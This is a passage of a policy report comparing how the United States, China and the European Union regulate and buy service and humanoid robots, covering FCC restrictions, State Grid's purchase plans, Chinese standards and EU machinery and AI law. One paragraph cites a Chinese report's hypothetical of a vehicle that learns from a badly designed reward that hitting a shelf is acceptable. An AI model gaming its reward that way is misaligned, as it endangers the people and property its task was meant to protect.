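### Security gains and safety costs

The listing does address one real way robots can hurt people, which is when someone else takes control of them. The agencies' finding cites specific incidents. According to FindLaw, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access in early 2026 to the cameras and maps of about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI, and reported the problem. K&L Gates describes two more incidents. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in robots made by Unitree, another Chinese company, that let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, which raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet". An April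 2025 report described what looked like a preinstalled back door in four-legged robots that gave access to the camera and full control of the machine.

These incidents are good evidence that robots already on sale are badly secured, but weaker evidence for a test based on the cost of parts. An American manufacturer can make the same software mistakes, and the test would not protect buyers from them. Origin matters most when a government has ordered a company to install a back door, since an honest security audit might not find it. Even then, the important fact is who writes and updates the software, which the Buy American test does not cover.

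Six days before the robot listing, the FCC barred new devices that contain logic-bearing hardware from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. It also proposed that manufacturers disclose the hardware and software components of their products, as medical device makers already do for software. Disclosure would be better targeted than the robot listing, and robot owners would benefit most if the FCC let them see the information.

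In its commentary *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the listing, argues that the government was right to act before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment did in communications networks. This is the best argument for moving early, and it justifies some loss of competition, because removing equipment from a network costs far more than keeping it out. The foundation also openly describes the listing as industrial policy that gives American manufacturers a protected market. That protection may lead to more robots from makers that an American regulator can inspect, but it also reduces the pressure on those makers to match any safer foreign products.

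The listing almost made robots already in use less secure. Under FCC rules that took effect in December 2025, manufacturers can't use the normal procedure for modifying authorized equipment once that equipment is on the Covered List. They would have lost the right to update the software of any foreign robot authorized before July, even to patch the flaws that the agencies cited. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) prevented this on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, manufacturers can send these robots software updates that reduce harm to consumers, such as security patches and fixes that keep the robots working. The FCC had learned from drones, whose owners waited 30 days for a similar waiver.

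The waiver is temporary, and a hospital that bought a foreign delivery robot in 2026 may well want to use it into the 2030s. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse, the hospital will have a networked machine that nobody is allowed to patch moving among patients. Before signing a contract, a buyer can reduce that risk by asking the supplier for a way to run the robot safely without a network connection.

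Second, the waiver covers only software, so hardware changes need separate permission. Hardware faults can be discovered years after delivery, as the corroded wiring in the government's airbag cars was. If a foreign robot had a brake that wore out early, its manufacturer might need a new waiver before it could put a stronger brake in models still on sale. The FCC might well approve the change quickly, but a safety fix should not have to wait for approval.

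The freeze on new models has a similar effect. Customers can keep buying the foreign robots that the FCC authorized before July 2026, but not their successors. If a Chinese firm's 2025 humanoid collapses when it loses power and its 2027 model lowers itself to the floor instead, Americans could buy only the 2025 model. Chinese manufacturers, which have large orders at home, may not find the American market worth the trouble of seeking approval.

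American safety researchers could also lose access to the newest machines. The FCC has proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development without authorization, down from 4,000. Forty is enough for most laboratories, but testing often depends on cheap foreign robots. The trial of the draft push test, for example, used a Unitree machine. A test developed only on American robots might miss the ways foreign robots fail, which would leave American laboratories with less to offer countries that still buy foreign robots.

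## China: state companies as large early buyers of robots

American officials judge a new ground robot mainly by where it comes from. Chinese firms already make most of the world's humanoids, so the Chinese government is more concerned with finding work for the robots. State-owned companies are planning bulk purchases while ministries and committees write the standards the robots should meet. State Grid, a state power company, has the largest known plan. State Grid serves 26 of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions, and China Southern Power Grid covers those in the south, according to *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* (Carol Yang, 2026). A robot maker that wants to work on China's power network therefore has two main customers.

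### State Grid's plan for 8,500 robots

According to Li (2026), in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, State Grid wants to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 5.8 billion yuan and spend another 1 billion on research and training. State Grid wrote the plan for internal use, and the news site Jiemian reported its contents in April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. The total of 6.8 billion yuan is about $995 million, the figure in Caixin's *China's State Grid to Invest Nearly $1 Billion in AI Robots* (2026). Jiemian's English article gives $9.4 billion, nearly ten times too high.

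Dividing each budget by the number of robots gives the unit prices.

| Robot | Main work | Number | Budget (yuan) | Price per robot (yuan) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot dog | Inspecting substations and power lines | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | $44,000 |
| Two-armed robot | Handling equipment, responding to faults | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | $88,000 |
| Humanoid | Live-line work | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5,000,000 | $731,000 |

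Live-line work means repairing a power line without switching it off. The humanoids make up 6% of the machines but 43% of the equipment budget, so State Grid is probably paying for specialised machines rather than standard models.

Labour savings alone would hardly justify that price. Li reports official estimates that each robot saves 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year. At that rate a robot dog would pay for itself within about seven months, while a humanoid would need six to ten years. The better reason to buy humanoids is that live-line work can electrocute workers. Li also gives a reduction of more than 90% in workers' exposure to high-risk work, but does not show how it was calculated.

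State Grid buys only a small share of humanoids. China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in all of 2025, so Xinhua's figure probably includes many small models, such as a 98 cm robot that teaches children to dance.

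State Grid matters far more by value. The research firm IDC put China's 2025 market for industrial robots with embodied AI at about 5.74 billion yuan, including 2.11 billion for humanoids, according to China Electronics News (August 2026). State Grid's 2026 equipment budget is about as large as that entire market, and its humanoid budget is larger than the humanoid part, so suppliers have good reason to accept almost any safety term it sets.

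The plan called for pilot orders in the first quarter, large purchases in the third and follow-up orders in the fourth. Progress seems to have been slower. In November, people in the industry told the business newspaper Yicai that power-sector robots were still in small trials and several years from large-scale use. The plan's robot dogs may be further along than its humanoids, since power companies have used inspection robots for years. State Grid signed a 1 billion yuan framework deal with the robot-dog maker Deep Robotics in 2023.

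### The specification behind the plan

Every robot bought under the plan must meet the *Technical Specification for Embodied Intelligence Equipment in the Power Sector* (电力具身智能设备技术规范), according to *国家电网启动近100亿具身智能采购,机器人规模化落地电力场景* (Chen, 2026). State Grid also prefers suppliers whose robots work closely with its own AI model, Guangming, and can run on local computers.

The text of the specification does not appear to be public, and neither do any tenders that cite it or any list of the test reports bidders must submit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether State Grid limits a robot's stopping distance or the force of its arms, whether an independent laboratory does the testing, or whether a supplier must report accidents.

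Public records from the first half of the year do not show a large State Grid order. In June a city-owned company in Yibin, Sichuan, named the robot maker Galbot as its first choice for an order worth 236 million yuan. *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下* (Xu, 2026) calls this the year's largest single embodied-AI award in China's public bidding records. State Grid's plan would produce several larger orders unless State Grid splits them into small lots.

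Related drafts, such as the Chinese Society for Electrical Engineering's *General Safety Requirements for Power Robots*, give some idea of what the specification might contain. That draft covers risk assessment, safe stopping, collision avoidance, limits on movement, separate zones for people and robots, operator training and distance from live equipment. Its header carries the code Q/GDW, which marks State Grid's company standards, so the drafters probably started from a State Grid document or template. If so, State Grid's internal rules are already becoming a text that other power companies can cite.

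State Grid also funds some of the research behind new standards. *Research on an Embodied Intelligence-based Technical Framework for Quality Optimization* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), funded by a State Grid research project, proposes a system of standards for live-line robots, with real-time monitoring of work quality. The China Electrotechnical Society has a separate draft standard for robots that connect and disconnect live cables in substations.

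The preference for Guangming has mixed effects on safety. If State Grid runs the model on its own computers, it can keep the records and decide when to update the model, and an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's server has one less way to reach the robots. But a robot's behaviour then depends on hardware from one company and a model from another, so the two can blame each other after an accident. The test results would also be of little use in predicting how the same robot behaves with its maker's own software, which is what a private warehouse would buy.

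Responsibility can be divided further when a robot maker works with an established supplier to the power companies. The humanoid maker UBTECH signed a partnership with Shenhao Technology in July 2026 to serve both State Grid and Southern Grid, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Partners with Shenhao Technology* (2026). If Shenhao signs the contract with State Grid, State Grid needs a flow-down clause to get fault reports from UBTECH.

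### What ordinary public buyers ask for

State companies such as State Grid buy under China's tendering law and their own purchasing rules. The Government Procurement Law instead covers government bodies, public institutions and publicly funded organisations that spend budget money, including universities and schools. The two kinds of buyer therefore have different duties, even though the state owns or funds both.

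Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, wanted three humanoids to help students learn programming and robot design, compete in events such as the RoboCup football tournament, and serve as a research platform. It asked for support for the programming languages Python and C++, open interfaces and compatibility with common robotics software. The robots also had to work indoors at temperatures from −5°C to 40°C.

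Tsinghua described reliability as durable hardware that can take hard use during competitions. None of the three purposes concerns the safety of students standing near the robot. This is only weak evidence about the contract, because a buyer would not normally put a stopping distance in a statement of purposes. Open interfaces make safety harder to assess. Students who can rewrite the controller can also remove its limits, so a manufacturer's test of the original software would not cover the robot they end up using.

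Tsinghua's tenders also include the law's general conditions for bidders. Bidders on a 2026 tender for a vacuum furnace must meet Article 22 of the Government Procurement Law, which requires legal capacity, a sound business reputation, the ability to perform the contract, a good record of paying taxes and no serious offences in the previous three years. Like the qualification checks in the transit authority example, these conditions apply to the firm, not its product. A Shanghai vocational school (2026) applied the same article to a 1.78 million yuan purchase of equipment for a robot training room. The delivery deadline was 31 November, a date that does not exist, which suggests that nobody checked the document very closely.

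The furnace tender also bars any supplier that designed the project, wrote its specification or provided testing for it from the rest of the purchase, a condition that matters more for robots. Southern Grid, State Grid's sister company, works quite differently. In September 2026 it signed an agreement with Unitree to develop technology and set standards together. Yicai quotes Wang Yongli, an energy researcher at North China Electric Power University, who sees the power companies changing from buyers of equipment into "technology definers". Previously they set the technical parameters, and suppliers adapted their products to pass.

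A partnership like this lets the people who know the substations work directly with the people who build the robots, and it also lets a likely bidder help decide what counts as a good robot. Chinese government bodies are not allowed to run an individual purchase this way, but the rule doesn't apply to state companies or to industry-wide standards.

### The June 2026 campaign

On 3 June 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a joint campaign to put robots to work in fields including manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and emergency response. Each of ten designated provinces must find at least 20 real uses, and each state company under the central government at least ten, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). The ministry and the regulator want more than 100 uses and 10,000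 robots in total.

Trivium gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for the 10,000 robots, while *China's 2026 Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the end of 2027. The official reporting form supports the earlier date, since participants use it to report how many robots they plan to deploy by November 2026. They can also list four-legged robots on the form, so State Grid's 8,500 machines could make up most of the total.

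The form includes a worked example from a battery factory, where workers risk electric arcs when they plug in test connectors that carry several hundred volts. A robot doing this job should recognise the connectors at least 98% of the time, place them within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed in at least 99% of attempts.

These are proper performance requirements, and a buyer could check them quickly. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 99%, and would take 75 minutes at 15 seconds each. But the requirement is modest, since a robot that just meets it would fail about once every 25 minutes of continuous work. Most failures would be harmless misses, but the form doesn't separate those from failures that damage the connector or cause an arc. It has columns for the user, the task, the type of robot,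 the partners and the number of machines, but none for accidents or near misses.

In its application form for the campaign, Shanghai asks users, robot makers, software developers and parts suppliers to apply together, change the workplace as little as possible and reuse existing equipment. Limiting changes keeps costs down and shows whether robots can work in ordinary workplaces. But to limit changes, applicants may leave out separate routes for robots and people.

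### Which standards are binding

Chinese standards come in several kinds with different legal force, but press reports often call them all "national standards". The table shows which kind each robot standard is.

| Kind of standard | Issuer | Who must follow it | Robot example | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | Central government | Everyone who makes or sells the product in China | None for humanoids | Early research |
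| Voluntary national | Central government | Firms that adopt it or sign a contract citing it | First six humanoid standards | Take effect in April 2027 |
| Industry | A ministry | Usually the same as for voluntary national standards | Humanoids in substations | Proposed in July |
| Society | A professional society | Firms that adopt it or sign a contract citing it | General safety of power robots | Draft |
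| Company | A company | Its suppliers, by contract | State Grid's specification | Required by the 2026 plan |

The first six humanoid standards, which include the grasping rates mentioned earlier, are presumably voluntary. In August the ministry's standards committee for humanoids was still doing preliminary research on mandatory standards.

The Standardization Administration of China commissioned 29 mandatory standards in June, and none mentions robots. Notice 41 (2026) lists 12 for farm and forestry machines, four for woodworking machines, and others for products such as electric wheelchairs and heated tobacco. The standard most relevant to robots sets basic security requirements for AI agents. The drafters have 18 months, so it should be ready around the end of 2027. It might apply to a robot that runs on such an agent, but the cybersecurity committee responsible for it is unlikely to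 specify how fast a robot must stop.

Industry standards are the most relevant ones for power companies. In July, the ministry proposed one for humanoid robots in substations (Tang, 2026, *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*). The main argument for using legs is that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of a substation's inspection points. The standard would define terms, set requirements in eight areas, provide common test methods and include rules for managing the robots from start to finish. Another proposed standard, for humanoids in home-appliance factories, focuses on how well they do the work.

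In late August the ministry also published a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). ISO is unlikely to finish its standard for balancing robots before mid-2028, so Chinese buyers may have their own tests first.

### Robot makers on the standards committee

The ministry set up its standards committee for humanoids and embodied AI in December 2025. On 28 February 2026 the committee published a standard system, a plan for the standards China should write. It has six parts: common foundations, AI models and computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, describes the safety and ethics part as covering the industry's whole life cycle.

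According to Global Times, two of the committee's vice-chairs are Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of Agibot. Li names both companies among State Grid's suppliers. The two vice-chairs will therefore help write standards that their companies' largest customers may later put in tenders.

Manufacturers also wrote much of the material that the American car standards were based on, but a regulator made it binding and could tighten it later. China has not yet made any safety standard for humanoid robots mandatory. Until it does, the robot makers on the committee have little reason to propose a limit that their own robots would fail.

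Robot makers know things that outsiders don't. At the committee's February meeting, Chen Jianyu, the founder of the robot maker Robotera, described a batch in which a few robots walked badly. The company eventually traced the fault to a worker who had applied glue poorly while assembling the motors. A buyer that tests one robot from a batch of a hundred would probably miss such a fault, so an order for 5,000 robot dogs needs at least a short walking test of every machine. Zhao Tongyang, who founded the robot maker EngineAI, said at the same meeting that a model stays competitive for one or two years at most. A standard that takes three years to write may therefore describe robots that companies no longer sell.

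The committee knows about this problem. Yin Chengxin, who heads planning in its secretariat, told Yang Pengyue of China Electronics News that its members want to begin work on a standard while a company is still developing the product. Yin said companies adopt standards that solve a problem, are practical and raise efficiency. A limit on robots' speed near people or a duty to report accidents would often not raise efficiency, which is a good reason to make such rules mandatory.

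### Identity numbers without accident reports

China has started to give humanoid robots identity numbers. In June 2026 the standards committee led the launch of a platform in Beijing to track robots from development through sale and repair to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). By August the scheme had issued more than 28,000 identities, but China shipped 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, so many robots still lack one.

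An identity number could do for a robot what a vehicle identification number does for a car. If three robots of the same model fall over in different cities, investigators could check whether they came from the same batch, and the manufacturer could trace the rest of the batch. But somebody has to report the falls, and the platform's published functions include maintenance and market approval, not accident reports.

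Yin said the committee wants to create an accident database and a system of market access based on safety, but did not say when, who would have to report accidents, or whether the public could read the results. The database would fill a gap, because there is little public information on injuries or near misses involving the robots that Chinese state companies already use. The power companies publish success figures instead. Southern Grid reports that robots in one Guangzhou district identify faults with over 90% accuracy and replace more than 80% of repetitive manual inspections. A missed fault on a routine patrol may be tolerable if a person inspects the equipment again later, but a wrong movement next to a high-voltage switch can kill someone.

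China's national cybersecurity standards committee described the hazards in more detail in its March 2026 report on industrial embodied AI, which covers four kinds of safety. Physical safety depends on measures such as force limits and emergency stops, and network safety on protecting data and commands from attackers. Control safety means that a robot stays stable when something disturbs it, and cognitive safety means that nobody can manipulate its learned models.

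The drafters give examples of hazards in factories. Dust could blind the laser navigation of a whole fleet of mobile robots at once. A vehicle trained with a badly designed reward might learn that hitting a shelf is an acceptable way to avoid an obstacle. An attacker could make a worn gear's vibrations look normal so that the maintenance system raises the alarm too late. A collaborative robot might also speed up suddenly, and emergency buttons and electronic fences may react too slowly to protect the person beside it.

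These are scenarios, and the report cites no accidents in which they occurred. It found no Chinese policy or complete set of standards specifically for industrial embodied AI. It proposes eight new standards, on subjects such as network protection, safe interaction with people and the assessment of algorithms, and names electric power among the industries that need them. The report is not binding, but State Grid could already turn much of it into tender questions, for example by asking each bidder what its robot does when dust blocks the laser.

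### Buying first and writing the rules later

When American agencies bought cars and bomb-disposal robots, the tests came before the large orders. In China, State Grid planned its purchases two months after the committee published its plan for standards and a year before the first six standards take effect. Any mandatory rules would come after those standards.

There is a good case for this order. Robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few customers want to go first, as Trivium notes. A state company can bear the risk and has engineers who understand the dangers of a substation. Substations are closed to the public, so a robot that falls over there endangers fewer people than one that falls over in a railway station. The robots could also take over work that now puts people near high voltage.

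Early trials also show the people who write standards what to test. In November 2026 Southern Grid held a contest at a training base in Dongguan with three tasks from everyday work: inspecting a substation, cutting the power in an emergency and checking a meter for voltage before replacing it. Yicai reports that 93 teams entered and 15 reached the practical round. Teams said that the floor and the position of the equipment were less predictable than in their laboratories. Many failed at opening cabinet doors, a task that a test written without such trials might have left out. Liang Shouyu, who runs an AI research centre at Southern Grid's digital subsidiary, attributes the failures to weak decision-making over long tasks and says that many robots at demonstrations only repeat programmed movements.

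Southern Grid seems to be learning from this. Liang says reliable control of movement is an absolute safety requirement for robots in the power sector, because a robot that loses control could destroy equipment or cause an electric shock. Liang also wants robots at remote substations to get up by themselves after a fall and never touch live parts. Yicai expects the standards to begin as company standards that set figures for inspection success, cabinet doors, battery life and emergencies, and require close to 100% reliability for critical actions. NIST's programme began in much the same way, but NIST was not buying the robots and had no sales target.

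The main argument against the Chinese approach is that the June campaign sets a target for deploying robots. The industry ministry promotes robot makers, helps to set the number of robots that state companies should deploy, and oversees the committee that writes the safety standards. Managers at state companies who deploy too few robots have to explain the shortfall in the November report, but the form doesn't require managers who deploy enough to report collisions. This doesn't show that anyone is hiding accidents. It does mean that the campaign rewards the number of robots deployed and collects no information that would support slowing down.

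Independent checks could make up for some of this. According to a later issue of China Electronics News, China opened a national pilot base for embodied AI in Hangzhou in May 2026, with more than 140 robots and over 40 test settings, including power inspection. If State Grid required every model to pass the same trials there and published the scores, hospitals and private factories could use the scores too. But such bases exist mainly to help companies turn prototypes into products, so their staff would need some independence from the firms they advise.

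### Whether State Grid's terms would reach other customers

Under the spillover model, most of State Grid's hardware requirements would probably stay in a separate version. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 robot dogs a year, 1,000 of them to State Grid, and a second version costs $3 million a year to maintain, as in the earlier example. The maker would build every dog to State Grid's requirements only if they added less than $333 (about 2,300 yuan) to the cost of each robot, which is under 1% of what State Grid plans to pay for a dog. Software that makes the robot lie down safely when its battery runs low could cost less than that. Shielding against the strong electric fields in a substation would probably cost more, and robots in warehouses don't need it.

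The 5-million-yuan humanoids are even less likely to affect other products, because few private customers repair live power lines. Their safety features could still spread if the ministry includes them in the industry standard for substations and other sectors copy the test methods. The two power companies wouldn't need to persuade each supplier separately, because some of the main suppliers already sit on the committee.

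If a manufacturer applies a contract term to every robot it makes, the term could also affect robots sold abroad. Chinese humanoid exports more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Chinese Institute of Electronics, although the United States now bars new foreign models that lack special approval. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia might therefore get a robot that stops more safely because State Grid demanded it. The accident records that would show whether it does would stay with State Grid unless the company published them or the planned database made them public.

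## The European Union: safety law first, contract terms second

State Grid plans to buy thousands of robots before China has any binding safety rules for them. In the European Union, the safety rules come first. Anyone who sells a machine there must first make sure it meets the essential safety requirements in EU law, whether the customer is a ministry, a supermarket or a household. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the machine to declare that it complies, and a machine without the mark may not go on sale.

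EU safety law leaves a public buyer less to add. If the law already requires a feature, no firm can legally sell a robot without it in the EU, so asking for it in a contract changes nothing. Contract terms still matter where the law has gaps or has yet to take effect, and both are true for robots with learned controllers.

### Who checks a learned safety function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, a form of self-attestation backed by legal penalties. For six categories, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, describes these categories as having a higher risk factor. Four cover older hazards, such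 as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

The manufacturer can choose among three ways to involve the notified body. The body can examine the design, after which the manufacturer checks its own production against the approved type. The body can approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. Or it can inspect every machine individually, which makes sense for a single custom-built robot but not for a fleet.

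The outside check covers only the learned safety system. Suppose a cart uses a neural network to plan its route, and an ordinary laser scanner on a separate circuit stops the cart near people. The network performs no safety function, so no notified body has to examine it. The scanner's maker can do its own assessment of the scanner if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep safety functions out of the neural network, a design the Pentagon's hazard standard also encourages.

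How many robots need the outside check depends on what "self-evolving" means. Most robot makers train a network, freeze it and change it only through updates. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in the customer's building, hardly any robot on sale needs the check. Intertek (2025) favours a wider reading that includes behaviour learned during training, though the company sells safety assessments and would profit from that reading. Parts of the regulation suggest the narrower reading, since they refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale. But a frozen network is about as hard to inspect as one that is still learning, so the reason for an outside check applies to both.

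The phrase also determines whether a robot's AI is high-risk under the AI Act (2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AI inside a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen network that watches for people would not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the high-risk duties. A buyer can settle the question for its own purchase by asking for an outside assessment of any learned safety function, frozen or not.

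Legged robots are harder to deal with, because no separate scanner can keep them upright. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid that collapses onto someone when the power fails seems to break both rules. But the regulation also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, and then requires it to come as close as possible. ISO hasn't finished its standard for balancing robots, so there is no agreed way yet to judge whether a manufacturer has done so. The buyer can at least read the instructions before ordering, since they must state the remaining risks and the conditions under which the machine stays stable, including in foreseeable breakdowns.

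### What the robot records and who learns of an accident

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of record. The control system must log interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, and keep these entries for five years. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on how its safety software makes decisions, and keep the data for a year. After a collision, this decision data could show whether the vision system had detected the person.

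Both records exist only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The regulation gives a hospital no right to demand them, even after its robot has knocked down a visitor. It does require the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to make that information easy to get at any time. The hospital could therefore note the version number straight after the accident.

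The regulation contains no general duty to report injuries. Manufacturers and importers must immediately inform the national authorities if they believe that a machine both breaks the rules and presents a risk. A manufacturer that considers its robot compliant therefore does not have to report an injury, even one as serious as a broken leg.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report any incident in which the system causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. It does not yet apply to robots. The supplier must tell the authority in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Suppliers don't have to report near misses, unlike under the American rules for medical devices.

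### What changed in 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to machines from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties and removed machinery from the products to which they apply directly. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to AI in machines, including the one that defines which systems are high-risk.

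The Commission must now write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the protection moves from one law to another. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

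| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The machinery directive of 2006 |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for certain listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products that it still covers directly, and the equivalent rules for machinery |

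Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to object to the Commission's text and can extend that by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by the beginning of April 2028.

Trade unions object to the change. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani blame the change on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and fear that the replacement rules will be weaker. Until those rules exist, manufacturers can rely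 on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

Their concern about the content is reasonable, because nobody has seen the new rules. But they overstate what machinery has lost so far. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply to machines, so the immediate loss is a year's delay, which other products also got. The Machinery Regulation also has some rules on learned behaviour. For example, a robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, takes a similar view. It notes that the existing safety requirements remain fully in force and that the reform's effect will depend on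 what the Commission writes.

The unions also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus excludes AI that only adds convenience, automation or efficiency, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger people. That should include the forklift's brake and a humanoid's balance controller. The word "self-evolving", which the Omnibus did not change, is the weaker point.

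A second gap, which has had less attention, concerns the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. The AI Act requires them, for example, to inform the supplier of a serious incident, but the Omnibus does not list these duties among those the Commission must transfer. From 2028, a manufacturer may therefore have to report an accident even though the machinery rules do not require the hospital to tell the manufacturer about it.

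The Omnibus also allows member states to let manufacturers test high-risk AI in machines under real conditions before sale, following a plan agreed with the authorities. A city could offer a hospital wing or a railway depot as a test site and use what it learns to write its purchasing specification.

### The Commission's model clauses

Public buyers can already ask for much of this by contract. The Commission supports a network of officials who buy AI, and the network publishes model clauses that any public body may attach to its own contracts. The clauses are based on a draft by the Dutch lawyer Naves (2023), *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*. The current edition dates from March 2025, according to a law firm's blog post (Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). It has a full version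 for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary on how to use them (European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*).

The clauses in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) aren't binding until a buyer puts them in a contract. The text carries a warning that it is a working document and not an official position, and that whoever uses it bears full responsibility.

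The 2025 update changed little of substance, so the main duties are still those of the 2023 draft, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes EU standard contractual clauses* summarises. The supplier must assess the system's risks, reduce them, and repeat the assessment as the system changes. It must manage data quality, and the contract sets out who owns the data sets and how long each side may keep them. The supplier must also provide technical documentation and instructions, build in logging, protect the system against attacks, help the buyer explain individual decisions, and submit to audits. The buyer's staff must be able to monitor the system, interpret what it does and override it.

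The contract duties closely follow the high-risk chapter of the AI Act, so a buyer who adopts them gets roughly what the law will later require. They are useful for robots, but their wording suits software that makes decisions about people. For example, a duty to explain a decision fits a refused benefit claim, but explaining why a robot didn't stop would require camera images and motor data, which the contract should name.

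The clauses also contain no figures. A supplier must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the buyer has to decide how often a vision system may miss a person. Acceptance, payment, delivery and liability belong in the main agreement, so a buyer who wants to require an acceptance test or hold back a tenth of the price must write those terms there.

The 2025 text refers throughout to the AI Act as it stood in 2024, before the Omnibus ended the direct application of the high-risk duties to machinery. A robot supplier could now argue that the high-risk version of the clauses doesn't fit its product. The buyer can prevent this by stating that the clauses apply to the robot regardless of its legal classification.

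### A city hospital buys delivery robots

Suppose a city hospital orders 20 wheeled robots in March 2027 to carry linen and meals, for delivery in June. When a neural network recognises a person in the camera images, it stops the robot. The robots aren't medical devices, so the Machinery Regulation applies to them. The new AI rules for machinery are due to take effect 14 months after delivery.

| Subject | What the law provides in June 2027 | What the model clauses add | What the hospital should write itself |
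|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | A notified body, if the network counts as self-evolving | Documents showing how the supplier meets the high-risk requirements | Outside assessment even if the network is frozen |
| Logs | Safety records, for the authorities only | Logging that also serves the buyer | Access to the data within a day of an accident |
| Accidents | A notice to the authorities if the robot breaks the rules and presents a risk | Corrective action and an updated risk assessment | A report of every injury and near miss |
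| Updates | A record of each safety software version | A new risk assessment when the system changes | Advance notice and a repeat of the stopping test |
| Control by staff | A stop control and the ability to correct a self-evolving robot | Staff who can monitor and override the system | Training for ward staff on every shift |

Suppose that on 10 September 2027 a hospital robot turns a corner, its network fails to recognise a patient with a walking frame in front of a bright window, and the patient falls and breaks a hip. Under the Machinery Regulation alone, the manufacturer would consider whether the robot breaks the rules, and would have nothing to report if it decided that the vision system had performed as documented. If rules like Article 73 already applied, the broken hip would almost certainly count as serious harm, and a manufacturer that heard about it the same day would have to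 report it by 25 September. With the model clauses, the hospital could demand the records and send an auditor. If the hospital had added its own reporting term covering the whole model line, it would also learn about a similar near miss at another of the manufacturer's customers.

The contract matters for longer than those 14 months because, under the Machinery Regulation, a machine has to meet the safety requirements that apply when it goes on the market. Unless the Commission decides otherwise, robots delivered in June 2027 will not have to meet requirements that start in August 2028, even if the hospital uses them until 2035. The incident reporting rules may be an exception, since they apply to the manufacturer's conduct rather than the robot's design. But the Commission has to put them in an annex about the design and construction of machines, where they fit awkwardly, and it is unclear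 whether they will cover machines already sold.

The clauses should cost the supplier little if it plans to keep selling in Europe, because it will have to do most of the work by August 2028 anyway. Suppose the documentation costs €100,000. Doing it 14 months early, at 5% interest, costs about €5,800, or €290 for each of the 20 robots. A supplier that doesn't expect to stay in the European market would have to charge the hospital the full €5,000 per robot, and the hospital might take a high quote as a warning about future support.

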